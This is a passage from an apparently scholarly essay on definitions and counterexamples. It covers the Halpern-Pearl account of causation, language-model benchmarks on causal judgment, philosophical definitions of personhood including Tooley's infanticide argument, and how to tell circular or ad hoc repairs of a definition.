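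An equation here works like a program instruction that sets the variable on its left. To find out what would have happened if Suzy's rock had missed, we replace the equation for SH with SH = 0 and leave the others alone. Billy's rock then hits and the bottle shatters. Suzy still throws, because the replacement doesn't change the variables on the right-hand side of the old equation. This has the same effect as Lewis's rule against reasoning backward.

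Joseph Halpern and Pearl published a definition of causation in these terms in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The version used here comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. It defines when a set of facts X = x is a cause of an outcome φ, given the equations and the actual circumstances. There are three clauses:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both actually the case.
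- **AC2.** There is a set W of variables such that, if we freeze them at their actual values w and change X to some other value x′, φ no longer holds. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the main condition. If W is empty, it is the but-for test, so everything that passes the but-for test is still a cause. Freezing some variables lets the definition also count causes that fail the but-for test because a backup would have produced the same effect. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

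AC2's restriction to *actual* values was added to fix an earlier version of the definition. The 2001 version also allowed variables to take values they never had, subject to some conditions, and in 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample. In it, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't. The 2005 version blocked this result with a stronger condition. The 2015 version blocks it more simply, by holding variables only at their actual values. Since C did shoot, the prisoner would have died whether or not A had loaded B's gun.

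### The bottle case, worked through

To test whether Suzy's throw caused the shattering, take X to be ST. AC1 holds because she threw and the bottle shattered. For AC2, freeze BH at its actual value, 0, and set ST to 0:

1. SH = ST = 0, so Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
2. BH stays at 0, although its own equation would now have made it 1.
3. BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so the bottle survives.

AC2 is therefore satisfied. AC3 holds automatically, because a single event has no smaller part to consider. Suzy's throw is a cause.

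In Step 2, Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle, yet his rock doesn't hit it. This is a strange situation, and Halpern isn't predicting that it would happen. He allows it because people explain why Suzy and not Billy broke the bottle by pointing out that her rock hit it and his didn't. Freezing BH holds fixed the fact that his rock didn't hit while we ask what her throw contributed.

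We must also test whether Billy's throw counts as a cause. If we set BT to 0, Suzy still throws, her rock still hits, and the bottle shatters. Freezing other variables at their actual values doesn't prevent this, as the table shows. The table leaves out freezing the other person's throw because it already has its actual value.

| Frozen at its actual value | Without Suzy's throw | Without Billy's throw |
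|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shatters | Shatters |
| BH = 0 | **Survives** | Shatters |
| SH = 1 | Shatters | Shatters |
| SH = 1 and BH = 0 | Shatters | Shatters |

One "survives" in a column is enough to satisfy AC2. Billy's column has none, so his throw is not a cause. It isn't part of a larger cause either, because any set of changes that saves the bottle must stop Suzy's rock from hitting it. With BH frozen, stopping her rock is enough by itself, so AC3 would remove Billy's throw from the set.

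### What a program can settle

A short program can fill in that table. Given the equations, the actual values and a suspected cause, it changes the cause while freezing each possible set of other variables, and reports whether the outcome ever changes. Halpern proved that the general problem is NP-complete even for a single event, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of variables grows. This hardly matters for short stories, because ten other yes-or-no variables give only 1,024 sets to try.

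The program settles one of the three claims in a counterexample, which is what the definition implies about the case. This would have caught a mistake like the one about rural neighbors, where a model's counterexample to a definition of "neighbor" was a case that the definition already covered. The program also partly helps to check whether the case is possible. Equations without loops always have exactly one solution for given starting values, so they can't be inconsistent, though the story that goes with them still might be.

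People have to judge what the right verdict is, since no calculation shows that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. A faulty computer program is different because a correct program can supply the right answer for comparison.

People also have to judge whether the equations fit the story. Suppose someone models the bottle case with only three variables and the equation BS = ST ∨ BT. Everything in this model is true, since the bottle does shatter if either person throws. But the model gives Suzy and Billy identical roles, so under the 2015 definition neither throw is a cause by itself, only the two together. The definition can therefore give different results for the same story, depending on which equations are used.

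In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that the equations are objective once someone has chosen the variables, because experiments could in principle show what happens when each variable changes. They think the choice of variables is partly subjective, but they offer some guidance. In a case of preemption, the model needs a variable whose value shows which candidate caused the outcome, as BH does here. In a murder trial, this could be the side on which the bullet entered. Variables also shouldn't be logically connected. If Martha says hello loudly, "says hello" and "says hello loudly" can't both be variables, because no experiment could make her do the second without the first. If adding more variables keeps reversing the verdict, a lawyer would be right to distrust the model.

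The approach defines causation using equations that already describe causal influence, so it may seem circular. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations cover every possible combination of events and don't include what actually happened, so they can't already contain the fact that Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, broke the bottle. This reply seems right about the equations but is less convincing about the choice of variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a proposed rule that a model must capture the "essential structure" of the situation. If that means its *causal* structure, then the rule makes the definition circular for anyone hoping to define causation in non-causal terms.

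Defenders of a definition can also answer a counterexample by changing the variables. In a counterexample by Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights when at least two switches match. One switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. The switch at 1 seems to play no part in this, but the 2005 definition counts it as a cause. Halpern first responded by keeping the definition and adding variables that describe how the lamp works, after which the definition no longer counted that switch as a cause. The new model may well be a better one, but changing it in response to the counterexample resembles Polemarchus's reinterpretation of "due" once the argument was going against him.

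A test for language models could prevent this by fixing the variables first. The model would submit a story, the equations for it and a proposed verdict. A program would discard any case where the definition gives the same verdict. People who had not seen the program's result would then judge whether the equations fit the story and whether the proposed verdict is right. Alternatively, a program could search small sets of equations for ones on which two definitions disagree, and the model could write a story to match. None of the studies described below used either design.

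### An antidote for no poison

Some definitions of this type fail even with a perfect program and careful modeling. Suppose an assassin plans to poison a victim's coffee but changes his mind. A bodyguard, not knowing this, adds an antidote that would have neutralized the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. The antidote surely didn't cause the survival, because there was nothing for it to prevent. Philosophers call this case *bogus prevention*.

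Let A be 1 if the assassin does *not* poison the coffee, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. Now compare a forest fire in which lightning strikes (L) and an arsonist drops a match (MD), either of which would have been enough to burn the forest (FF):

VS = A ∨ B

FF = L ∨ MD

All six variables equal 1, so the two cases differ only in the names of their variables. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) concludes that any definition depending only on the equations must give the same answers in both. But the match seems to be a cause of the fire, while the antidote doesn't seem to be a cause of the survival. If both judgments are right, this pair of cases refutes every possible definition that uses only equations and values.

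This relies heavily on two verdicts, and both are open to doubt. Halpern says that most people would deny that the antidote was a cause, but he gives no survey data. Lewis set aside cases like the fire, where two causes have an equal claim, because he had no firm opinions about them.

Under the 2015 definition, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but it is part of one, because the antidote and the absence of poison together are a cause. Halpern thinks this isn't so unreasonable, since the victim would have died if there had been poison and no antidote. But the lightning and the match have the same status, since each is only part of a cause. Halpern also suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense. The antidote counts as a cause if we accept this suggestion, but rejecting it would mean that the match isn't a cause either.

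One repair is to consider only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened when deciding whether something was a cause. The antidote matters only in a world where someone poisons the coffee, and poisoning coffee is not normal, so we ignore that world. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) works this out in detail, and mentions in a footnote that some readers didn't find it unusual for an *assassin* to poison a drink. Their objection is fair, because "normal" can mean common, permitted, customary or typical of a kind of person, and an act can be normal in one of these senses but not in another. A program can apply the repaired definition only if someone tells it how normal each alternative is.

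The other repair adds a variable. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) introduces PN, for "the antidote neutralizes poison":

PN = ¬A ∧ B

VS = A ∨ PN

There was no poison to neutralize, so PN = 0. If we freeze PN at 0 and imagine the coffee poisoned, the victim dies. The absence of poison is now a cause by itself, and the antidote is no longer part of one, which matches the usual verdict.

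However, the same trick works on the fire. Halpern considers adding a variable for "the match burns the forest without lightning", which has the same form as PN, and the lightning then becomes the only cause. So we need a reason to include the extra variable in the coffee story but not in the fire story. A reasonable answer is that neutralizing poison is a chemical reaction that either takes place or doesn't, while "the match without the lightning" only combines two facts already in the model. The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue more generally that supposed pairs like this come from models that leave out too much. They may be right, but explaining the difference still takes knowledge of poisons and fires that isn't in the equations.

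A variation on the story is a counterexample to the 2015 definition itself. This time the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. But the antidote protected the victim only from a poisoning that would not have happened without it, and Halpern agrees that calling it a cause seems unreasonable. He again appeals to normality, since a world with the poison and no antidote contradicts the story.

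### How models judge causal stories

The studies of language models and causation test whether a model can judge a story that someone else wrote. None tests whether a model can invent a counterexample or repair a definition.

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of language models' causal judgments with people's. It uses 144 causal stories from 20 cognitive science papers, with 25 yes-or-no answers to each collected from people online. People mostly answered yes to 48 stories, mostly answered no to 50, and were close to evenly divided on 46. The paper compared these three labels with the models' answers. GPT-4, the best of the models, matched the label on 43.1% of the stories, while answering "no" every time would have matched on about 35%. The models also gave different weight than people did to factors such as whether someone had broken a rule. GPT-4 is now several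 generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

In one of the stories, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is sitting on it when Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break. Under the but-for test, Suzy is just as much a cause, because the horse would have held Billy alone. Lewis would say that this is not a counterexample to the test, because people are picking out the cause that interests them, as they do with the gardener and the Queen. Some philosophers and psychologists think instead that norms are part of the concept of causation. Until that dispute is settled, a majority answer to "Did Suzy cause it?" is good evidence of how people talk, but it may not be evidence against a definition.

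Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, combined language models with theories of causation. Their benchmark has 1,093 questions of the form "Did X cause Y?" The first 133 use stories whose answers came from experiments on people. The researchers wrote 30 more by asking about a different event in an existing story. GPT-4o then produced the other 930 by rewriting most of these 163 in new settings.

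Their method has three stages. A model first lists the events in the story. It then judges several properties of each event, including whether it is a cause under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition, whether it broke a norm and whether someone intended it. Finally, a fixed set of rules turns these judgments into a yes or no, with the model helping to compare how responsible different events were. These are some of the accuracy figures:

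| Model | Question alone | First two stages | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |

Answering yes every time would score 53.8%. Four people who tried 100 of the questions averaged 65.75%. Their average is a weak standard because the "correct" answer is whatever the majority said in the original experiment, even if the majority was 51%.

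For most of the models, nearly all the improvement came from the rules. But Zhang and colleagues had also used those rules to check the benchmark. Given the researchers' own labels for each event, the rules produced the accepted answer to all 930 rewritten questions. The results therefore show that models can supply useful inputs to rules that already fit this benchmark, but are weaker evidence that the rules would predict people's verdicts on new kinds of story. The method also improved scores on the older questions from which the benchmark was built (GPT-4 rose from 62.5% to 74.6% on those about causation), but these use the same stories, so they aren't an independent test.

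The system did not compute the Halpern-Pearl definition either, because the model judged in words whether an event met the definition's conditions and wrote no equations for a program to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a formal component. Their analysis also suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on the plain but-for test and made little use of its own judgments about the fuller definition. Relying on the but-for test would fail in the cases, like Suzy's throw, that led philosophers to abandon it.

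Three papers from 2026 are further from the task. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* gives models a short story and a causal claim and asks whether the claim is valid, with preemption among the traps. Its correct answers come from Pearl's theory instead of a survey, so they don't depend on which causes people like to mention, but the paper assumes the kind of theory that a counterexample might challenge. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares people's and models' estimates of probabilities in causal systems. Step-by-step reasoning brought the less human-like models closer to people, up to a correlation of about 0.85. A model could estimate such probabilities well and still be unable to identify who broke the bottle. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* compares models with human judgments of responsibility and blame, using stories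 that two psychology experts label independently. Blame differs from causation, since a careful driver can cause an accident without being to blame for it.

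## Personhood: when experts keep the definition and reject the verdict

Most philosophers gave up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief after reading Gettier's cases. Definitions of personhood have survived cases that look just as damaging. Several of the best-known definitions imply that newborn babies are not persons, and some philosophers acknowledge this but keep the definitions anyway.

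In *The Failure of Theories of Personhood* (1999), Beauchamp treats John Locke's seventeenth-century definition as the classical example. For Locke, a person is a thinking, intelligent being that can "consider itself as itself", the same thinking thing at different times and places. He distinguished being a person from being a man, meaning a human being, and used cases to argue that the same man need not always be the same person.

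A rival definition is that a person is any member of the human species. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, discusses a version from John Noonan, an opponent of abortion, who counted anyone conceived by human beings as human. Warren replies that "human" has a genetic sense and a moral sense, in which a human being is someone with full moral rights. The usual argument against abortion is that killing innocent human beings is wrong, and fetuses are innocent human beings, so killing fetuses is wrong. The first premise is obvious only in the moral sense, and the second only in the genetic sense.

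To find a better definition, Warren imagines a space traveler who meets unfamiliar beings and has to decide whether they are people or food. She suggests he look for five traits: consciousness (especially the capacity to feel pain), reasoning, self-motivated activity, the ability to communicate about indefinitely many topics, and self-awareness. A person need not have all five, and the first two may be enough. She insists only that a being with none of them is not a person.

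That claim is very hard to refute, but it doesn't support her conclusion for every fetus. She says a fetus has none of the traits at any stage, yet later grants that a seven- or eight-month fetus can apparently feel pain, which is part of the first trait. For late fetuses she has to rely on a vaguer claim, that they resemble persons too little to have a significant right to life.

Dennett's 1976 essay *Conditions of Personhood* gives six necessary conditions for being a person. Persons are rational. We can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to them. We take a certain attitude toward them, and they can return it. They can communicate in words, and they are conscious in some special way, such as being conscious of themselves. The early conditions are easy to meet, since Dennett is willing to ascribe "wants" to a potted ivy that grows toward the light. The last is much harder,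 and includes the ability to reflect on one's own desires and try to change them. He doesn't claim that the six are together sufficient, because he thinks personhood is an ideal that real beings only approximate, and any threshold would be arbitrary. So a counterexample to his account would have to be a person who fails to meet one of the conditions.

The species definition is too narrow because it excludes intelligent aliens. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, says that we couldn't deny rational Martians a right to life just because their bodies differ from ours, and Warren says the same of self-aware robots or computers, if anyone ever builds them. The definition also seems too broad, since it includes a living human body that has permanently lost consciousness.

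The other three definitions can include Martians, but they seem to exclude newborns and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. If they require someone to be thinking right now, they also exclude anyone in a reversible coma. In a doctoral dissertation, Lenart (2014) treats such exclusions as a reason to reject all definitions based on rationality, and grounds personhood in relations of care instead.

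### One word, several notions

Whether a newborn is a counterexample to Locke's definition depends on what "person" means. In the descriptive sense, which philosophers often call metaphysical, a person is a being with certain psychological properties. Hardly anyone thinks a newborn can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times, so in this sense Locke's definition correctly excludes newborns.

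On the moral notion of personhood, calling something a person implies something about its rights or responsibilities. In his 1972 paper, Tooley uses "X is a person" to mean only that X has a serious moral right to life. If newborns have that right, a definition that requires self-awareness is too narrow. Beauchamp points out that by 1983 Tooley preferred to use "person" as a purely descriptive word. With that usage, newborns are no longer counterexamples to the definition, but they can still be counterexamples to the separate claim that only persons have a right to life.

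The moral notion can also mean moral agency. Beauchamp suggests that a moral person can judge actions right or wrong and has motives that others can judge morally. Newborns aren't moral persons in this sense either. He raises cases where a definition might include too much. A rational, self-conscious being could be a computer, a dangerous predator or an evil demon with no sense of right and wrong. Such a being would show that Locke's psychological properties are not enough for moral agency. Locke's definition would still describe a kind of mind, though he also called "person" a "forensic term" for agents capable of a law, which may exclude the demon.

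In law, a person is whatever a legal system treats as a holder of rights and duties, which usually includes companies. A company is not a thinking being, but it is a counterexample to Locke's definition only if he was defining legal persons. A legislature can change who is a legal person by passing a statute, without necessarily changing anyone's moral status. Warren also separates the legal question from the moral one. She finds it understandable that the law classifies killing a newborn as murder or homicide, since it has no category that fits better, but she denies that it is murder in the moral sense.

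Beauchamp would drop the word "person" from moral argument and ask directly which properties give a being which rights. He thinks the capacity to suffer gives a being some moral protection whether or not it is a person. Dropping the word would prevent many misunderstandings, but it wouldn't settle whether newborns have a right to life, which is what Tooley and his critics disagree about.

### From capacity to potential

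Tooley holds that a being has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is one. He starts from the idea that a right to something obliges other people not to take it from you if you want it. You can't want something without having the concepts involved. He argues that the right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences. If someone reprogrammed an adult's brain with entirely new memories, beliefs and character, the body would survive, but we would say that the adult's right to life had been violated. So only a being that can want to continue as a subject of experiences can have this right.

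A person in a temporary coma doesn't seem to want anything. Tooley therefore loosens his account of rights so that others can violate your right to something even if you don't want it now, as long as you would want it if you weren't temporarily unconscious, emotionally disturbed or conditioned not to want it. He admits he can't word this exactly. But the coma patient still has the concept of a self, and so still meets the self-consciousness requirement if it requires only having a capacity, not using it at every moment.

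Newborns don't have the capacity yet, so the obvious next repair is to count potential as well. Tooley calls the result the *potentiality principle*. Under this principle, if some property gives adult humans a right to life, anything that will develop that property in the normal course of its development already has a right to life. The principle covers newborns, and conveniently, its defenders needn't say what the property is. It also covers fetuses from conception, which is why opponents of abortion find it useful and why Tooley wants to refute it.

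His counterexample is a kitten:

1. Imagine a chemical that, injected into a newborn kitten's brain, would make it grow into a cat that can think and use language as adult humans do. Such cats would have the same right to life as we have.
2. It would not be seriously wrong to leave a kitten uninjected and kill it instead.
3. There is no moral difference between choosing not to start a process and choosing to stop it before it reaches its outcome, if the motive is the same, stopping it takes almost no effort, and nothing else of moral importance is at stake.
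4. So it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten that someone had already injected, provided it had not yet developed the new abilities.
5. The injected kitten has the same potential as a human fetus. So if killing a fetus is seriously wrong, its potential can't be the reason.

Tooley concludes that the potentiality principle is too broad because it implies that the injected kitten has a right to life, and he judges that it has none. But step 2 is about an *uninjected* kitten, which won't become rational in the normal course of its development, so believers in potential can comfortably accept that step. Tooley needs step 3, which he calls the moral symmetry principle, to extend the verdict to the injected kitten.

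Tooley defends it with a story about Jones, who wants Smith dead. In one version, Jones shoots him. In the other, Jones sees that a bomb is about to kill Smith and happily says nothing, though he could easily warn him. Jones seems equally bad in both. Tooley concludes that killing usually looks worse than letting someone die because the motives usually differ, or because saving someone takes effort.

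The story supports the symmetry principle when the victim has the same rights in both versions, as Smith does. A believer in potential will say that the injection gave one kitten a right to life that the other lacks. Killing that kitten would then violate a right, so something else of moral importance is at stake and the symmetry principle doesn't apply. Tooley therefore seems to assume part of what he is trying to prove. His opponents still have to say that killing the injected kitten is as serious as killing a child, and many people will find that hard to believe even without the symmetry principle.

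Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, reports that Christopher Kaczor challenges both the symmetry principle and the conclusion Tooley draws from the kitten example. Kaczor also thinks the objection from potential is itself flawed, so it doesn't much matter whether Tooley has refuted it.

Warren uses a different case against the appeal to potential. Aliens capture her space traveler and plan to turn his cells into hundreds of thousands of new people. She thinks he may escape, even if he would lose only a day of freedom by staying. If she is right, potential people have at most a weak claim against actual ones. That would be enough for her conclusion about abortion, though it isn't a counterexample to the claim that potential people have some right to life, which she is willing to leave open.

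### Biting the bullet

If the potential to become a person doesn't count, newborns don't meet the definition. Tooley accepts this and concludes that killing a baby shortly after birth can be morally acceptable. He suggests a cutoff, such as a week after birth, to use until psychologists find out when a child first has the concept of a continuing self.

Philosophers say someone *bites the bullet* when they keep a definition or theory and accept a verdict that seems wrong, as Lewis did with the Queen and the unwatered flowers.

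Warren also keeps her definition, but in a 1982 postscript she tries to make its implication for newborns easier to accept. She agrees that newborns are not persons, yet argues that killing them is almost never justified in her society, because they are very close to being persons, other people are eager to adopt them, and most people would rather pay for their care than let them die. This helps her position, because people feel most strongly that killing babies is wrong, and she can mostly agree. But two of her reasons depend on what other people want, while most people probably think that killing a baby wrongs the baby.

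The best-known philosophers who accept their theory's counterintuitive implications are utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. Their theory seems to imply that it would sometimes be right to punish an innocent person. Smart (1961), in *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics*, suggests not worrying too much about such cases because ordinary moral thinking is often muddled or mixed up with doubtful metaphysics. In a passage from 1973, he adds that he is concerned with what our moral customs ought to be, not what they are.

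Bishop (1992), in *The Possibility of Conceptual Clarity in Philosophy*, quotes that passage and argues that the right response to a counterexample depends on what the definition is for. He describes three possible aims:

- **Analysis** tries to find the simpler concepts that make up a concept in people's minds.
- **Explication** tries to match the way people apply a word in all the clear cases.
- **Revision** tries to replace a concept with a better one.

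One clear counterexample is enough to defeat an explication, but a revision can survive it because it was never meant to match ordinary use. Chemists identify gold as the element with atomic number 79. If that element were a purple liquid in some possible world, many people wouldn't call it gold, but this is no objection to the chemistry. Bishop says a counterexample defeats a revision only if it shows that the new concept fails to serve its purpose in its theory.

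Smart's defense makes sense if he is revising morality, and Tooley could say something similar. But a moral definition of "person" is presumably meant to tell us who has a right to life and why, and it is hard to see how anyone could check such a definition without relying on some judgments about who has that right. Bishop himself cites John Rawls, who thought that a theory of justice has to be checked against our considered moral judgments. So even if we call Tooley's definition a revision, the newborn case still counts as one piece of evidence among others.

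Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, notes that philosophers give counterexamples different weight in different fields. They abandon theories of knowledge over a single convincing case, while utilitarianism has survived many. He thinks the moral philosophers' approach is usually closer to the truth, and that even the definition of knowledge as justified true belief might be correct. Intuitions have often been wrong. Slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years, and people once thought whales were fish.

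Weatherson would judge a theory by how well it fits our intuitions, whether it has unacceptable theoretical consequences, whether it picks out something theoretically important, and how simple it is. A counterexample shows that a theory fits our intuitions less well, but the theory may still do better overall than its rivals. Even a very simple theory can conflict with far too many intuitions to be true. One example is the theory that you know every truth as long as you exist. Weatherson also says that violating a strong intuition counts against a theory more than violating a weak one, that many people give less weight to obscure or fantastic cases, and that a violation counts less if we can explain why the intuition misleads us.

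By these standards, the newborn case counts heavily against Tooley's view. The case is familiar and realistic, and few moral convictions are stronger than the one against killing babies. Tooley's kitten case is extremely far-fetched, yet he trusts his judgment about it and rejects the common judgment about newborns. He explains this by saying that when philosophers reject infanticide without argument, we should suspect a taboo, and he compares the reaction to earlier generations' horror of masturbation.

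But a reaction can be visceral and also correct. Tooley thinks it would be terribly wrong to torture a kitten for an hour, and most people's reaction to that is visceral too. Ichikawa, in *Explaining Away Intuitions*, argues that explaining an intuition away is harder than philosophers have sometimes appreciated, although he also thinks they exaggerate the importance of doing so. The example of slavery shows that moral intuitions can be badly wrong, but it doesn't clearly help Tooley either, because the mistake was to deny people rights they had, which is what his critics think he does to newborns.

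A better argument for treating definitions of personhood as revisions uses a test that Weatherson borrows from William Ramsey for whether a concept is a loose cluster of features with no strict definition. If it is, critics should easily find things that fall under the concept but lack one of the proposed conditions, and should rarely find things that meet all the conditions but don't fall under the concept. Counterexamples to definitions of "game" follow this pattern, and those to definitions of knowledge mostly don't. The standard cases against Locke and Dennett, at least on the moral reading, are about people whom the definitions leave out, so personhood looks more like "game". If that is right, no short definition is likely to match ordinary use, and anyone who wants one will have to accept a counterintuitive verdict about some case. This doesn't settle which case, but excluding newborns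 seems a poor choice if another definition can include them with less counterintuitive verdicts elsewhere.

### What a test should grade

These works are philosophical arguments, and none includes a test of a language model. But they suggest how a test on personhood would have to differ from one on causation.

Suppose a model offers the newborn as a counterexample to Tooley's definition. Marking it valid would treat an open dispute as settled against him, but marking it invalid would penalize the model for raising the most important objection to his view. The grader could instead ask for the case, the sense of "person" it targets, and the premise that a well-informed defender would reject. There is usually a right answer about whether the definition implies the verdict and whether the case fits the stated sense of "person".

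The verdict itself is worth grading only where people on all sides accept it. Tooley gives some examples. A definition of a person that requires the ability to move excludes adults who are completely paralyzed, and one that requires physical independence excludes conjoined twins who can talk but could not both survive being separated. A model should lose marks for saying that the personhood of these people is controversial. Otherwise, it could do well by calling everything disputed.

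In disputed cases, the grade should depend on how precisely the model identifies the disagreement. In the kitten case, a good answer would name the symmetry principle and explain why someone who thinks potential matters morally could reject it. "People disagree about abortion" is true but shows no understanding of the argument. "A defender could bite the bullet" should also get no credit by itself, because it is true of every definition. The answer would have to give reasons for the definition that don't depend on the case, and explain why so many people would be wrong about the verdict. Graders who disagree about newborns could still agree on whether an answer does this.

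## Repairing a definition without circularity or ad hoc exceptions

A philosopher who accepts a counterexample but wants to keep most of the definition has to repair it. When Drucker and Mahowald asked models for repairs, they told the models not to switch to a different concept, trivialize the definition or merely list exceptions. The last two bans correspond roughly to two faults that philosophers often complain about. A *circular* repair relies on the concept that the definition should explain. An *ad hoc* repair has nothing in its favor except that it removes the counterexample.

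### Three grades of circularity

A definition is most plainly circular when it contains the word it defines, as in "To know something is to infer it from something you know." To test for this, we can keep replacing the word with its definition and see whether it disappears. One substitution here gives "to infer it from something you infer from something you know", and further substitutions lengthen the sentence without removing "know". A definition should let us rewrite every sentence containing the defined word as a sentence without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls this requirement *eliminability*.

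Seeing the word on both sides isn't enough to reject a definition. Mathematicians define powers with two equations:

m⁰ = 1

mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ · m

The second equation uses powers to define powers, but it isn't circular, because each substitution lowers the exponent until it reaches 0. For example, 2³ becomes 2² · 2, then 2¹ · 2 · 2, then 2⁰ · 2 · 2 · 2, which is 8.

A definition can also be circular through another term. If someone defines a cause as an event that produces another event, and then defines "produces" as "causes", neither definition looks circular by itself. We can find the circle by looking up the important words in the definition, then the important words in their definitions, and so on, to see whether the original word reappears. A dictionary always contains some circles, because it has finitely many words and defines each of them using others. So the test needs an agreed list of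 words that may stay undefined. "Like" could reasonably be on that list if we are defining "friend", but not if we are defining "affection".

The hardest kind of circularity to spot is a condition that only someone who already has the concept can apply. Suppose we repair the definition of knowledge by requiring that the belief be "justified in the right way". This condition doesn't use the word "know", and looking up "right way" in a dictionary won't lead back to it. But if we can only explain "the right way" as "the way knowledge requires", we have to decide whether Ines knows that the library has *Middlemarch* before we can decide whether her justification is of the right kind. Goldman's "appropriate" causal link risks the same circularity until someone explains what makes a link appropriate.

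One test for circularity is to hide the defined word and ask someone to sort cases using only the conditions. Suppose a definition of "friend" requires liking someone "in the right way." If the person can't sort a case without asking what that way is right for, the condition is circular. They may also hesitate because a condition is vague, which is a different fault. "Like" has borderline cases, but people can tell whether one person likes another without using the concept of a friend. Anyone running this test on a language model should also ask it which details of the case meet the condition, since it may guess the hidden word and answer from what it already knows about the concept.

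Circular conditions are hard to attack with counterexamples. If a critic describes a justified true belief that isn't knowledge, the defender can always reply that the belief wasn't justified in the right way. A contest that rewarded definitions only for surviving attack would therefore reward circular repairs.

### Circular definitions that still inform

Some circular definitions are still useful. One example is the definition that a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Nobody could learn the concept of red from this, but we can find out whether a tomato looks red to people by asking them, without first establishing that it is red.

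In 1997 the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone distinguished two kinds of circularity, and the distinction fits this case. A definition is *analytically* circular if it states its conditions using the concept it defines. It is *inferentially* circular if whether something meets the conditions depends on which things the concept really applies to. A definition can be analytically circular without being inferentially circular if the concept appears only inside a description of what people think or how things look to them.

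Burgess (2008), in *When is circularity in definitions benign?*, argues that this test is too demanding, because definitions that most philosophers consider harmless fail it. The definition of red might fail, since "normal light" may just mean light in which red things look red. Burgess replies that when we make everyday inferences about color, we aim for what we have good grounds to assert, not a guarantee of truth. Understood that way, the definition is not inferentially circular, because we can have good grounds for calling the tomato red without first checking the light against things that really are red.

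A definition can even be circular beyond rescue and still settle most cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with an invented predicate, G:

*x is G if and only if x is Socrates, or x is Plato and is G, or x is Aristotle and is not G.*

The definition makes Socrates G and rules out everything except him, Plato and Aristotle. Either answer is consistent for Plato. Neither is for Aristotle, because he fails the condition if we suppose that he is G and meets it if we suppose that he isn't. In the *revision theory* of definitions, we start from a guess about which things are G, apply the definition to get a better guess, and repeat. Socrates counts as G every time we apply the definition, while Aristotle's status switches at every step. Supporters of the theory think that truth is a circular concept of this kind, and that the status of sentences like "What I am now saying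 is not true" switches in the same way.

The online essay *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* points out that programs that sort data into clusters also use a circular pair of definitions. A cluster's points are those that fit its parameters, and its parameters are averages over those points. This works because the data limit which answers are consistent. By contrast, if a big dog is defined as a dog that isn't small, and a small dog as a dog that isn't big, any dog could be either.

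It seems better to judge a circular definition by how many cases it settles than to reject it outright. "Justified in the right way" does badly by this standard because it doesn't settle the cases that prompted the repair.

### What makes a repair ad hoc

Suppose someone answers Gettier by adding a fourth condition to the definition of knowledge: "and it is not a Gettier case". What is wrong with this depends on what "Gettier case" means. If it means a justified true belief that isn't knowledge, the repaired definition is:

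K ↔ (JTB ∧ ¬(JTB ∧ ¬K))

The right-hand side simplifies to JTB ∧ K. The whole formula then means only that all knowledge is justified true belief, which is compatible with Gettier's cases. The formula no longer specifies when a justified true belief counts as knowledge, so the repair is circular.

If "Gettier case" instead means any story on a list, such as Gettier's own two about the coins and the Ford, the definition is no longer circular. But it is ad hoc, and because Ines's story isn't on the list, she still counts as having knowledge.

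Requiring that a belief rest on no false premises is a better kind of repair, although it failed too. The requirement has an independent justification, because a conclusion drawn from a falsehood is usually true only by luck, and someone could have said so before reading Gettier. It also applies to cases that nobody had in mind when proposing it, including the case of the miscounted audience, where it gives the wrong result.

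These differences suggest two tests. The first is whether anyone can give a reason for the new condition without mentioning the counterexample. The second is whether the condition changes the verdict on any case that isn't a near copy of the counterexample. I trust the second test more, because a fluent writer can think of a reason for almost any condition after adding it. An ad hoc repair might still be correct, since a concept can have an odd exception, but the counterexample alone gives no reason to think the concept has only one exception.

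### Barring, listing and finding the step that failed

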